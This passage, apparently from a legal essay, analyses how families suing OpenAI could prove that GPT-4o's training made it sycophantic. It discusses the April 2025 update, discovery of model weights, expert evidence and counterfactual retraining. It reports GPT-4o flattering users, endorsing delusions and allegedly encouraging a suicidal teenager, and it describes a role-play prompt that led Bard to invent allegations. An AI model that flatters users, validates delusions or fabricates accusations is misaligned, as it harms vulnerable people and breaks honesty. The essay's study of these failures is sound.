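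The choice of conversations can change the result. OpenAI measured sycophancy in two ways when it introduced gpt-5-main, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as the successor to GPT-4o. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Sycophancy fell in all three comparisons, but none of them measures how either model responds to a suicidal teenager.

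Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's behaviour. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley asked Google's chatbot Bard what Henderson had been accused of, and it declined to answer. When they began the same question with "Be a great private investigator", it invented detailed allegations of academic misconduct, which an expert who tried only the plain question would have missed.

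Long conversations are harder to test because each message from the user responds to the model's last reply. If an expert sent Adam Raine's messages to a different model, the messages would soon appear to answer things that model had never written. The expert could instead copy the real conversation up to a chosen point and compare only the next reply from each model. That is a fair test of a single reply, but it would not show whether the other model would have taken the conversation in a different direction weeks earlier.

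An expert also has to say whether a rate is per reply or per conversation. Suppose a conversation has 300 replies, each with the same independent chance *p* of endorsing a delusion. The chance of at least one endorsement is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 97% if *p* is 12 in 1,000 and 78% if *p* is 5 in 1,000. OpenAI could therefore argue that the alternative recipe would have spared few users from seeing an endorsement, while the plaintiff could argue that it would have cut the average number per conversation from 3.6 to 1.5. Which figure matters more depends on whether a single bad reply or the accumulation of them caused the harm. Real replies are not independent, since a model that has agreed once may well keep agreeing, so an expert should also measure the per-conversation rate directly.

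The plaintiff should also distinguish the training choice they blame from the change they propose. If the fault was a reward signal based on users' approval, OpenAI could have left it out, given it less weight or strengthened another signal to counteract it. A proposal for "more safety training" doesn't specify which of these changes OpenAI should have made, what the extra training data would have contained or at what stage OpenAI would have used it.

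Companies already publish parts of such claims. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version launched on 3 October. It uses other AI models to check whether each reply in named sets of test conversations breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also says the October update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards on distress. Together these give a behaviour, a set of conversations and a change in the rate, but comparing two finished models does not by itself show which training choice caused the change.

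### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best public evidence about a particular training choice in GPT-4o comes from OpenAI, which published two explanations of an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to improve the model's default personality, and that the model's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result. The post identifies a behaviour and a rough cause but not what OpenAI changed in training, so a reader could not use it to repeat the training without that change.

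OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, is much more useful. It explains that each major update to GPT-4o involves new post-training with several reward signals, which score whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, among other things. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

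Invented scores show how that could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins by 0.70 to 0.66 if approval makes up a fifth of the total, but loses by 0.72 to 0.60 if approval makes up two-fifths. The order reverses once approval counts for more than a quarter. A plaintiff could therefore propose leaving out the approval signal or limiting its weight. Limiting it would preserve some of the signal's value, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out.

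Before release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, including offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) and an A/B test. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to attract thumbs-up ratings. Good results in the A/B test were therefore weak evidence that the model was better for its users.

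Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

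By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

For a plaintiff harmed during those few days, the previous version is an unusually strong alternative. OpenAI had already trained it, knew how to run it for hundreds of millions of people, and chose it over the update once the problem was clear. The plaintiff would not have to retrain a model to show that the alternative was feasible.

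OpenAI's explanations give weaker support to the narrower claim that leaving out the thumbs-up signal would have been enough. The company called its analysis an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The three changes allow eight combinations, including none of them. If the flattery needed all three, dropping any one would have prevented it, but if the thumbs-up signal caused most of the flattery, the other two would hardly matter. An expert would have to train models with several of these combinations to find out.

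### What the update leaves open about earlier versions

Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT began in September 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and ended before the April update. The version OpenAI restored after that update may be the one he was using when he died, so his parents can't offer it as the safer alternative. OpenAI may also point out that it found that version more balanced.

The two posts also don't show how OpenAI trained the GPT-4o it first released in May 2024. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to the model, each with new post-training. OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward signal in April 2025, which suggests that earlier training did not include it in that form. But the 29 April post describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models. Perhaps earlier versions used the same feedback less directly or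 gave it less weight, though only the company's records could show whether they did.

OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy probably applies to the earlier versions, because the company said after the withdrawal that it was adding one. This would help a plaintiff who argues that OpenAI tested GPT-4o carelessly, but it would not show a better way to train the model.

As another alternative for the original release, the Raines could propose training GPT-4o on OpenAI's July 2022 rule for conversations about self-harm. According to TIME, that rule required ChatGPT to refuse such conversations with an answer such as "I can't answer that". Before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI changed the guidance so that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation".

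That is precise, but the Raines would still have to prove two things. The first is that the new wording changed the sample conversations or the instructions to the people comparing replies, since a written rule has no effect on a model until someone uses it in training. The second arises because the new guidance also prohibited encouraging self-harm. If GPT-4o did encourage Adam, it broke OpenAI's written rule, and his parents would need evidence that teaching it to stay in such conversations made that failure more common.

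*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the family's side, says that OpenAI twice weakened its suicide safeguards to increase engagement. A jury may care a great deal about that motive, but a training experiment can't test it, and OpenAI's reasons don't affect how well the alternative recipe would work.

### How deep the change goes

Plaintiffs can propose changes to different stages of training. The earlier the change, the more of the training an expert has to repeat, because each stage builds on the ones before it.

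| What the developer would change | Example | What an expert would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tell the model not to endorse accusations against relatives | Run the finished model with both sets of instructions |
| Fine-tuning data | Add conversations in which the assistant gently questions a delusion | Repeat the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning after it |
| Reward signal | Leave out thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | Repeat the reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint before it |
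| First-stage data | Remove or label harmful text | Train a new base model, then repeat all the post-training |

A new system prompt is the easiest alternative to test, though it is not a change in training. It may also be too weak, since OpenAI changed its prompt on a Sunday night in April but still began replacing the model the next day.

An expert who changes the fine-tuning might stop too early, before training the model with the reward signal. Better sample conversations could teach the model to question delusions, and the original reward signal could then teach it to agree with users again. The fine-tuned model would look safer in the expert's tests, even though the finished product would be no safer. To test a reward signal fairly, the expert also needs OpenAI's other signals and the weight of each one. If the expert uses a home-made scoring system instead, OpenAI can say that the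 experiment tested a different training recipe.

A change to the first-stage data is the hardest alternative to test, since few companies could afford to train another base model of GPT-4o's size. The idea is still plausible. Henderson and his co-authors describe a method in which developers label text as harmful or clean during this stage and later steer the model towards imitating the clean text. Google used a version of it for PaLM 2, the model behind Bard in 2023. Google's use shows that a developer could apply the method, but it doesn't show how the method would have affected GPT-4o.

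A plaintiff will usually do best to propose the shallowest change that would have prevented the behaviour, because it is easier to test and leaves fewer side effects to argue about. Even a change that is easy to describe can have serious side effects. Henderson and his co-authors give the example of a developer who avoids defamation suits by training a model to write only positive things about people. The model would make fewer false accusations, but it would also hide real wrongdoing. In a good claim, the plaintiff therefore also specifies which abilities the alternative recipe should preserve.

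### Safer products without safer training

Much of what families want from OpenAI would not require retraining GPT-4o. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says that the complaints emphasise guardrails, behaviour in a crisis, and whether monitoring signals should have made the product act differently. OpenAI gave a similar response to the Raines' amended suit in a statement to Futurism, citing crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. That system depends partly on training, since it works only if OpenAI has trained a safer model.

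A missing filter can be a fault in ChatGPT's design, but if the company's employees should have noticed the danger and stepped in, the fault may not be in the design. Ramakrishnan argues that when humans have to do the monitoring, their doing it badly cannot plausibly make the model defective. Even an automated monitor may not count as part of the product, for instance if it runs separately, checks all of a company's models and never sends its conclusions back to them. He thinks negligence law suits these cases better, because a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care without first deciding which software belonged to which product.

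An expert testing an alternative recipe should keep the filters the same for both models. Otherwise, a drop in harmful replies could be due to a better filter rather than the training. It also helps to run the comparison both with and without the filters, because the original filter might have blocked most of the replies that the new recipe prevents. In that case, users would have noticed little difference.

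### Whether anyone designed the model

Ramakrishnan has a more fundamental objection to talking about alternative designs. Because software finds a model's parameters by automated trial and error, he describes them as "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that a system prompt is part of the design. If the developer used the prompt to tell the model to put great weight on pleasing users, a plaintiff could reasonably trace a delusion-validating reply to that choice. But if the prompt was fine and the developer failed to find a dangerous tendency before release, the plaintiff's real complaint is about testing. Jurors would still have to consider an "alternative design" under California's risk-benefit instruction. He thinks this could confuse them, or at best be a roundabout way of asking how much testing the company should have done.

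Plaintiffs can reduce this problem by claiming negligence too. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design under both strict liability and negligence. Ramakrishnan doubts that this removes the confusion, since the same jurors hear the same evidence for both claims. He cites *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), in which a California appeal court held that a jury could not find both that a vehicle's design was sound and that General Motors had been negligent in designing it. A jury confused about the alternative design might therefore reject both claims.

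Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, had already answered an earlier version of this objection from Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, who argued that product liability treats an AI system as an object and plays down the human work behind it. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she replied that a plaintiff can support a product claim with the developer's choices, including how it picked training settings, cleaned data and tested the model. In a later essay, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she added that manufacturers already have a duty to test their products, and quoted a court that treated testing as part of finding out whether a product's risks outweigh its benefits. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, similarly stresses that people choose an AI system's data and decide how to train, test and tune it.

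Ramakrishnan calls Sharkey's point "true enough" but replies that a legal test built around finished products can still distort how much those choices matter to a jury.

Sharkey seems right when the plaintiff can point to a choice in the training recipe. A metallurgist chooses a steel beam's alloy and cooling rate without placing each crystal. Likewise, someone at OpenAI decided to reward GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, though nobody set its parameters by hand. A plaintiff can avoid much of the confusion by telling the jury that the design is the recipe. Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger when nobody can name a choice that made the model dangerous, and the plaintiff knows only that better testing would have revealed the danger.

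The April update involved both kinds of fault, and each requires a different comparison. To prove the fault in the recipe, a plaintiff would compare the released model with one trained without the new reward signal. To prove the fault in the testing, they would have to show what OpenAI would have done with a bad result. Gabriel Weil argues that such links are hard to prove, and bases his case for strict liability partly on this difficulty. OpenAI released the model in April despite its testers' unease, so one more warning might not have stopped it. But OpenAI gave the lack of hard evidence as a reason for going ahead, and has since promised to block releases over this kind of behaviour. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be fairly lenient here, because judges often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

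### Why nobody has to explain a single reply

OpenAI may still argue that if its engineers can't say why GPT-4o wrote a particular sentence, a plaintiff can't blame the training method for it. Ramakrishnan answers similar arguments with cases about human error. A court can decide that a company trained its drivers badly by looking at their training and their accident rate, without knowing what happened in a driver's brain.

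In the invented claim about relatives, the original recipe produced 12 harmful replies per 1,000 and the alternative produced 5. If a careful experiment confirmed those figures, the original recipe would have caused a net 7 extra harmful replies per 1,000, although nobody could tell which of the 12 were the extra ones.

Explaining one reply would not be enough for the plaintiff either. Suppose an engineer traced a harmful sentence to a single sample conversation in the fine-tuning data. If the model learned the same habit from thousands of other samples, removing that one would barely change how often it produced such sentences. The plaintiff could explain the sentence convincingly but would still have no safer training method to propose.

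## Getting the model, the records and admissible expert evidence

To find out whether GPT-4o would have been safer without the thumbs-up reward signal, an expert needs material that only OpenAI holds. The public has also lost access to most versions of the model. Once the expert has a result, the family's lawyers still have to persuade a judge to let the jury hear it.

### What each level of access can prove

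Anyone with a ChatGPT account can measure how the product behaves. An expert could send it 1,000 messages from imaginary users who suspect their relatives, and count how often it endorses the suspicion. But the count wouldn't show whether the cause was the reward signal, the sample conversations used in training, or a system prompt instructing the model to be supportive. Comparing two public versions rarely helps, because developers usually change several things between releases, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

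Businesses can also connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an API. The customer writes the system prompt and ChatGPT's stored memories aren't used, so testing a model this way rules out ChatGPT's own system prompt and memories as explanations for its behaviour. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, where they train a private copy of the model on sample conversations the customer uploads. If 500 careful conversations stopped GPT-4o from endorsing accusations, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had a cheap remedy. It would not show what caused the behaviour, because fine-tuning adds to the original training without replacing it.

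An expert who has the weights (the file of the model's parameters) can run the exact version a family used, without filters, as often as necessary, and can train it further with methods that a fine-tuning service doesn't offer. But the finished weights already contain the effects of the original reward signal, and nobody can simply subtract them. With earlier checkpoints, the expert can compare the model before and after a stage of training. If its replies challenge delusions before reinforcement learning and endorse them afterwards, the expert has found the stage responsible, though not which part of it.

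An expert can run a cheaper test on the reward model, the second model that scores replies during reinforcement learning. The expert gives it pairs of replies to a deluded user, one that agrees and one that gently disagrees, and records which scores higher. If the agreeing reply usually scores higher, OpenAI was rewarding agreement. The expert would still have to show how strongly the finished model responded to that reward. The most direct method is to repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint with one change, which also requires the data and all the reward signals.

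OpenAI may already have run part of the experiment. The company tested each of the main changes in the April 2025 update separately, which suggests it trained versions containing one change without the others. If it kept those versions, an expert could compare them without training new ones. Internal messages could also show who knew about a problem and which remedies the company rejected, but they can't establish how an untried remedy would have worked.

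| Access | What an expert can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How often the behaviour occurs | Whether training, the system prompt or something else caused it |
| Fine-tuning service | Whether extra training reduces it | What caused it in the first place |
| Weights | How the exact version behaves without filters | Which stage of training was responsible |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The stage at which the behaviour appeared | Which choice within that stage mattered |
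| Training data and reward models | What the developer taught and rewarded | How strongly the finished model responded |
| Internal test results and messages | What the company knew and which options it tried | Whether an untried option would have worked |

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API for the time being (OpenAI, 2026). Business customers could still use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI now plans to shut down the API versions of GPT-4o dated August and November 2024 on 14 January 2027 (OpenAI). Both versions predate the April 2025 update, so testing them can't show how that update behaved.

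OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Any fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o will stop working when the version it was built on does. An expert who wants to use these services therefore has about a month left, and should save complete records of every test, because nobody will be able to repeat the tests through the ordinary API.

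*OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reported on 3 February that the judge who grouped the families' California cases had also paused them until a trial judge took over. Ten days after that report, OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT. *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the plaintiffs, called the withdrawal an important victory for the families and said that OpenAI seemed more interested in avoiding liability than in users' safety. The retirement protects users, but it also prevents independent experts from testing the model.

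A developer can retire a model without deleting it. OpenAI uses "shutdown" in its schedule to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, and it says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards. So OpenAI can apparently keep some retired models running when it has a reason to.

### Whether OpenAI has to keep the weights

In the United States, a company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a pause in the case does not suspend that duty. OpenAI has known about the Raines' claims since August 2025 at the latest. GPT-4o's weights are relevant to a claim that OpenAI trained it badly, so the duty should cover them. No public ruling in the ChatGPT injury cases appears to have decided whether the duty covers the weights, checkpoints or reward models.

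It would help the families to ask for an order that lists the items by name. Each family needs the version of GPT-4o that was in use on the dates of its conversations. Storage is a weak excuse for deleting finished weights, because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A checkpoint from which training can resume may be several times larger, because it also contains running averages that the training software uses, and a company may save hundreds of these checkpoints.

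If evidence disappears, the penalty depends on the court and on why it disappeared. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic information that was lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that can't be restored or replaced. A judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. California's standard jury instructions let jurors draw a similar conclusion if a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence. Losing a checkpoint in a routine clean-up would therefore probably bring a milder penalty than deleting one to hide it.

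In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step". Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own, but not litigation. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

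Anthropic's promise would keep the finished model available for testing, but it doesn't mention checkpoints, training data or reward models, and it doesn't give outsiders access. *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers can no longer use retired models for comparative studies, and says only that Anthropic hopes to make them public again at some point. A plaintiff suing Anthropic would still need a court order to get access.

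### How American courts order access

Before trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant material, a process called discovery. Both the federal rules and California's let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, so a family can ask to test a model as well as read documents about it. Judges consider whether the likely value of the material justifies the burden of producing it. OpenAI would have a stronger objection to a request to do a new training run, because discovery generally covers what a party already has.

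Copyright suits provide the best examples so far. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. The *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Meta to produce the post-training data it had used to train Llama to avoid intellectual-property violations. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson reasoned that the authors did not have to prove their case before obtaining evidence for it.

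Hixson refused to order Meta to produce data for its other safety categories, which included suicide and self-harm, because the authors had asked only about efforts to stop Llama from reproducing copyrighted text. A family whose relative died by suicide could make a much better argument for the suicide and self-harm data if they asked for that category by name.

He also refused the raw material behind the datasets, because there was far too much of it and most was of doubtful value. For Llama 2, Meta left out millions of examples from outside suppliers and used 27,540 better ones from its own contractors. This limit might not hinder an expert much, because the contractors' examples are the ones that shaped the model, and a small team could read a good sample of them.

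Access often comes with strict conditions. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by book authors, the parties agreed in September 2024 that the authors' side could inspect training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a secured computer with no network connection. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and could take notes but not copy data into them. The inspection agreement has been reused in other cases, and most such arrangements resemble the older rules for reviewing secret source code (Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of training data in AI litigation*). Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a judge went further in January 2025 and ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4.

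A laptop in a locked room is adequate for finding a copied novel, but it is nearly useless for retraining a model, which takes a large number of specialised chips. A court could instead have OpenAI run the expert's code on its own machines and release only the results. Someone independent would then have to check that the company had supplied the right checkpoint and run the code unchanged.

The news publishers' suit against OpenAI shows how long the process can take. The New York Times sued in December 2023 and asked for training records the following February. In a July 2026 filing that gives only their side, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, saying they had needed at least 14 motions and 11 hearings to get evidence. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not efficiently search its training data, and that one of its witnesses contradicted this in April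 2026. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and continuing to delete some after a judge ordered it to stop.

The publishers have won some useful orders. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million ChatGPT outputs that predate the company's filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). A similar order in an injury case would let an expert see how a model behaved before a filter hid the problem. But two months earlier, a magistrate judge had largely rejected requests to widen discovery in the same litigation (Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*).

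### Secrecy, security and other people's conversations

A developer can reasonably object that its training recipe is among its most valuable secrets. Courts usually respond with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. These limits can exclude good experts. The legal blog Internet Cases describes a dispute where a court barred plaintiffs from showing confidential AI material to a professor who built tools to interfere with AI training. He was not a commercial competitor, but the court thought the risk of competitive harm outweighed the plaintiffs' need for him. A developer could make the same argument about some AI safety researchers, which would leave families with fewer experts.

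The security objection is strongest for the weights. A leaked document shows competitors what it contains, but anyone with enough hardware can run a leaked model and train away its safeguards, and the company can't recall it. This risk is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's machines during testing, but not to refuse testing altogether.

The privacy objection concerns people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. When Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, the company argued in a filing quoted in Law360's *OpenAI* that complying would make it disregard commitments to "hundreds of millions of people". It also complained about the engineering work involved. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

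Stein later upheld Wang's orders that OpenAI produce 20 million chat logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for relevant conversations instead of producing the whole sample. Stein agreed with Wang that the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected users well enough. A commentary critical of the order, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, argues that people can often trace supposedly anonymous data back to individuals.

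This worry is greater in an injury case, where the relevant logs would include strangers' conversations about suicide. Families can avoid some of the problem by testing models with their own relatives' conversations and with invented ones. They can't avoid it entirely if they blame the thumbs-up signal, because its data came from users' reactions to real conversations. OpenAI could let an expert's software process that data without letting anyone read it, but this would make errors harder for the expert to spot.

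### Disclosure in Europe and the six-year rule

Article 9 of EU Directive 2024/2853 matters a good deal in Europe because most courts there have nothing as broad as American discovery. Once a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in the same way. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present complicated evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

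A family could use test conversations from the public product to make its claim plausible, then ask the court to order disclosure of the records it needs to trace the cause. If the developer disobeys the order, the directive's presumption of a defect applies. The disclosure article concerns evidence that a defendant already holds, so a court would have to interpret it broadly to order a new training run. The article also doesn't specify what developers must keep before anyone sues.

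The Future of Life Institute's model bill for American states would require a developer to keep a model's records, including test results, incident reports and logs of its behaviour, for at least six years after release. If the developer failed to produce them, the court could infer that they were unfavourable. The bill doesn't require proof that the developer destroyed anything on purpose, which would make it easier to use than Rule 37(e).

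But the records it lists concern control, safety procedures and testing. It doesn't expressly mention weights, checkpoints or reward models, so a developer might comply and still leave an expert unable to repeat the training. Six years may also be too short if a company keeps offering a model for a long time, because the period runs from release, not the injury.

Plaintiffs can't use record-keeping rules to get the results of a test that nobody ran. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy before May 2025, so it would have no earlier results to give a family that asked for them. Ramakrishnan argues that the fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

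### What an expert has to satisfy

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in the federal cases, such as Emily Lyons's. The expert must be qualified, and the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show that these requirements are "more likely than not" met. The committee behind the change thought too many judges had been leaving it to juries to weigh weaknesses in an expert's basis or method.

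Judges applying the rule still use the questions the US Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), including whether an expert has tested a theory, how often the method gives a wrong answer and whether other specialists accept it.

The coordinated cases are in state court, where the leading decision is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, said that the university had ruined a clinical trial of its product. Sargon had made a profit of about $100,000 in 1998, but its expert compared it with the largest companies in the industry and estimated lost profits of roughly $200 million to more than $1 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's testimony. It said that judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative, that rest on material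 an expert can't reasonably rely on, or that the material doesn't support. But they must not choose between competing expert opinions just because one seems more convincing.

California also has a separate test for new scientific techniques. *People v. Kelly* (1976) requires that they be generally accepted among the relevant scientists. OpenAI might invoke this test against a novel way of retraining models. The family could answer that researchers routinely change one part of a training recipe and measure the effect.

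Courts often exclude experts who have not tested the designs they propose. In *Cummins v. Lyle Industries* (1996), a woman injured while operating an industrial trim press offered testimony from an engineer who thought the manufacturer could have designed it more safely but had not tested his alternatives. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his exclusion. It said that an expert has to consider whether a new design would work with existing equipment, how efficient it would be, and what it would cost to install and maintain, and that most of these questions need testing. In *Dhillon v. Crown Controls* (2001), the same court excluded experts who thought a stand-up forklift should have had a door but had not tested one.

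Other authority is more favorable to plaintiffs. The Restatement's comments do not require a prototype, and in *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999) the Texas Supreme Court said that a family did not have to build and test a car transmission to prove a safer design. These authorities don't really contradict *Cummins*, because they concern what a plaintiff must prove, while *Cummins* concerns whether an expert's reasoning is reliable enough for a jury to hear. An engineer may be able to support a design with drawings, calculations and similar products already in use, without building it.

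### The expert who has not run the recipe

Suppose a family's expert has not trained any model but says that halving the weight of users' approval would have cut GPT-4o's endorsements of delusions from 12 per 1,000 replies to 5. A judge would probably let the expert explain how reward signals work and what OpenAI's records show about them, but would be much more likely to exclude the figure of 5. No accepted formula converts the weight of a reward signal into a rate of harmful replies, so the expert has no equivalent of an engineer's calculations. The expert also can't say how the change would have affected the model's other abilities, which is the kind of gap that got the engineer's opinion excluded in *Cummins*.

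The court might admit a more modest opinion, that the change would probably have reduced the behaviour. The expert could base this on published experiments, the scores that OpenAI's reward model gives to flattering replies, and the company's decision to restore the previous version. In California, where the family doesn't have to prove that a safer recipe existed, this could be enough to answer OpenAI's claim that nothing better was available. In Texas, the case could end if the court excludes the expert.

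Rule 702 has no exception for an expert whose opponent holds the evidence, even if only OpenAI could have run the full test. The family should therefore ask for the checkpoints and computing time early and get a ruling on the request. If OpenAI resists, the family can ask the judge to stop it from criticising the expert for not testing GPT-4o. Meanwhile, the expert can run the recipe on a smaller public model, but will need a reason to think that the result carries over to GPT-4o. OpenAI would otherwise argue that the two models are too different to compare, as Sargon and the giants of its industry were.

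The family's side also has to be careful with unfavourable test results. In *Tremblay*, OpenAI asked for every prompt that the authors suing it had tried on ChatGPT, including those that hadn't supported their claims. The court treated that testing as lawyers' protected preparation, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). Lawyers can therefore explore a model privately before they sue. But an expert who testifies in federal court must disclose the facts and data they considered, and one who saw only the worst 20 replies out of 5,000 would be easy to discredit. It is safer for the expert to write down the test in advance, run it afresh and report every result.

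OpenAI's experts have to meet the same standards. If one of them testifies that any training recipe that produced less flattery would have made GPT-4o much less useful, the family can ask which recipes OpenAI tried. If its expert tested nothing, OpenAI will find that harder to explain than a family would, because it has the checkpoints, the data and the computers.

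## Retraining the model with one thing changed

An expert who has GPT-4o's checkpoints, data and reward models can test a family's claim directly by repeating part of the training with one thing changed and seeing whether the harmful behaviour changes too. This is called counterfactual fine-tuning, although the repeated part is often reinforcement learning. The result can help either side. If the model still endorses delusions at the same rate when retrained without the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI has good evidence that the signal did not cause the behaviour.

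### Running the experiment

In an invented example, the expert tests the claim that GPT-4o agreed with users' accusations against their relatives in 12 of every 1,000 replies because OpenAI rewarded it for thumbs-up ratings. The expert trains two models from the last checkpoint before OpenAI introduced that reward. The expert uses the original recipe for the first model, which serves as the control, and removes only the thumbs-up reward for the second.

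The expert needs a control even if OpenAI still has the deployed model, because the expert's copy of the training will never match OpenAI's exactly. The chips and software may differ, and some data may be missing. Any of those differences could explain a gap between the alternative model and the deployed one, whereas the alternative model and the control share them. The control also shows whether the expert has recreated the problem. If the control agrees with only 2 accusations per 1,000 replies, the experiment has failed, and a score of 2 for the alternative model would neither support the family nor clear OpenAI.

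Both models should train on the same amount of data and use the same amount of computing. If the expert deletes 10,000 flattering sample conversations from the fine-tuning data, the alternative model trains on less data and may behave better only because its training changed it less. The expert can avoid this by replacing the deleted conversations with neutral ones of similar length.

Removing a reward signal raises a similar problem. Suppose the total reward is 0.6*P* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*A*, where *P* is the primary signal, *S* is safety and *A* is users' approval. Without *A*, the reward is 0.6*P* + 0.2*S*, which equals 0.8 × (0.75*P* + 0.25*S*). The penalty *βd* for moving away from the starting model stays the same size, so it counts 1.25 times as much relative to the reward. The alternative model might flatter less only because it learned less of everything. The expert could raise the remaining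 weights to 0.75 and 0.25, but each signal would then count for more than in the original recipe. It is probably best to train both versions and compare the results. Some training software rescales rewards automatically, which avoids this problem.

The control and the alternative then answer the same test conversations, none of them from the training data, with the same system prompt and settings. The people or software scoring the replies shouldn't be told which model wrote them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12 and 5 agreements per 1,000 replies at the usual level of statistical confidence, the expert needs about 2,700 replies from each model. With only 200 each, the expert would expect two or three agreements from one model and one from the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training also involves chance, so a second run of the same recipe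 can produce a somewhat different model, and collecting more replies doesn't remove that variation.

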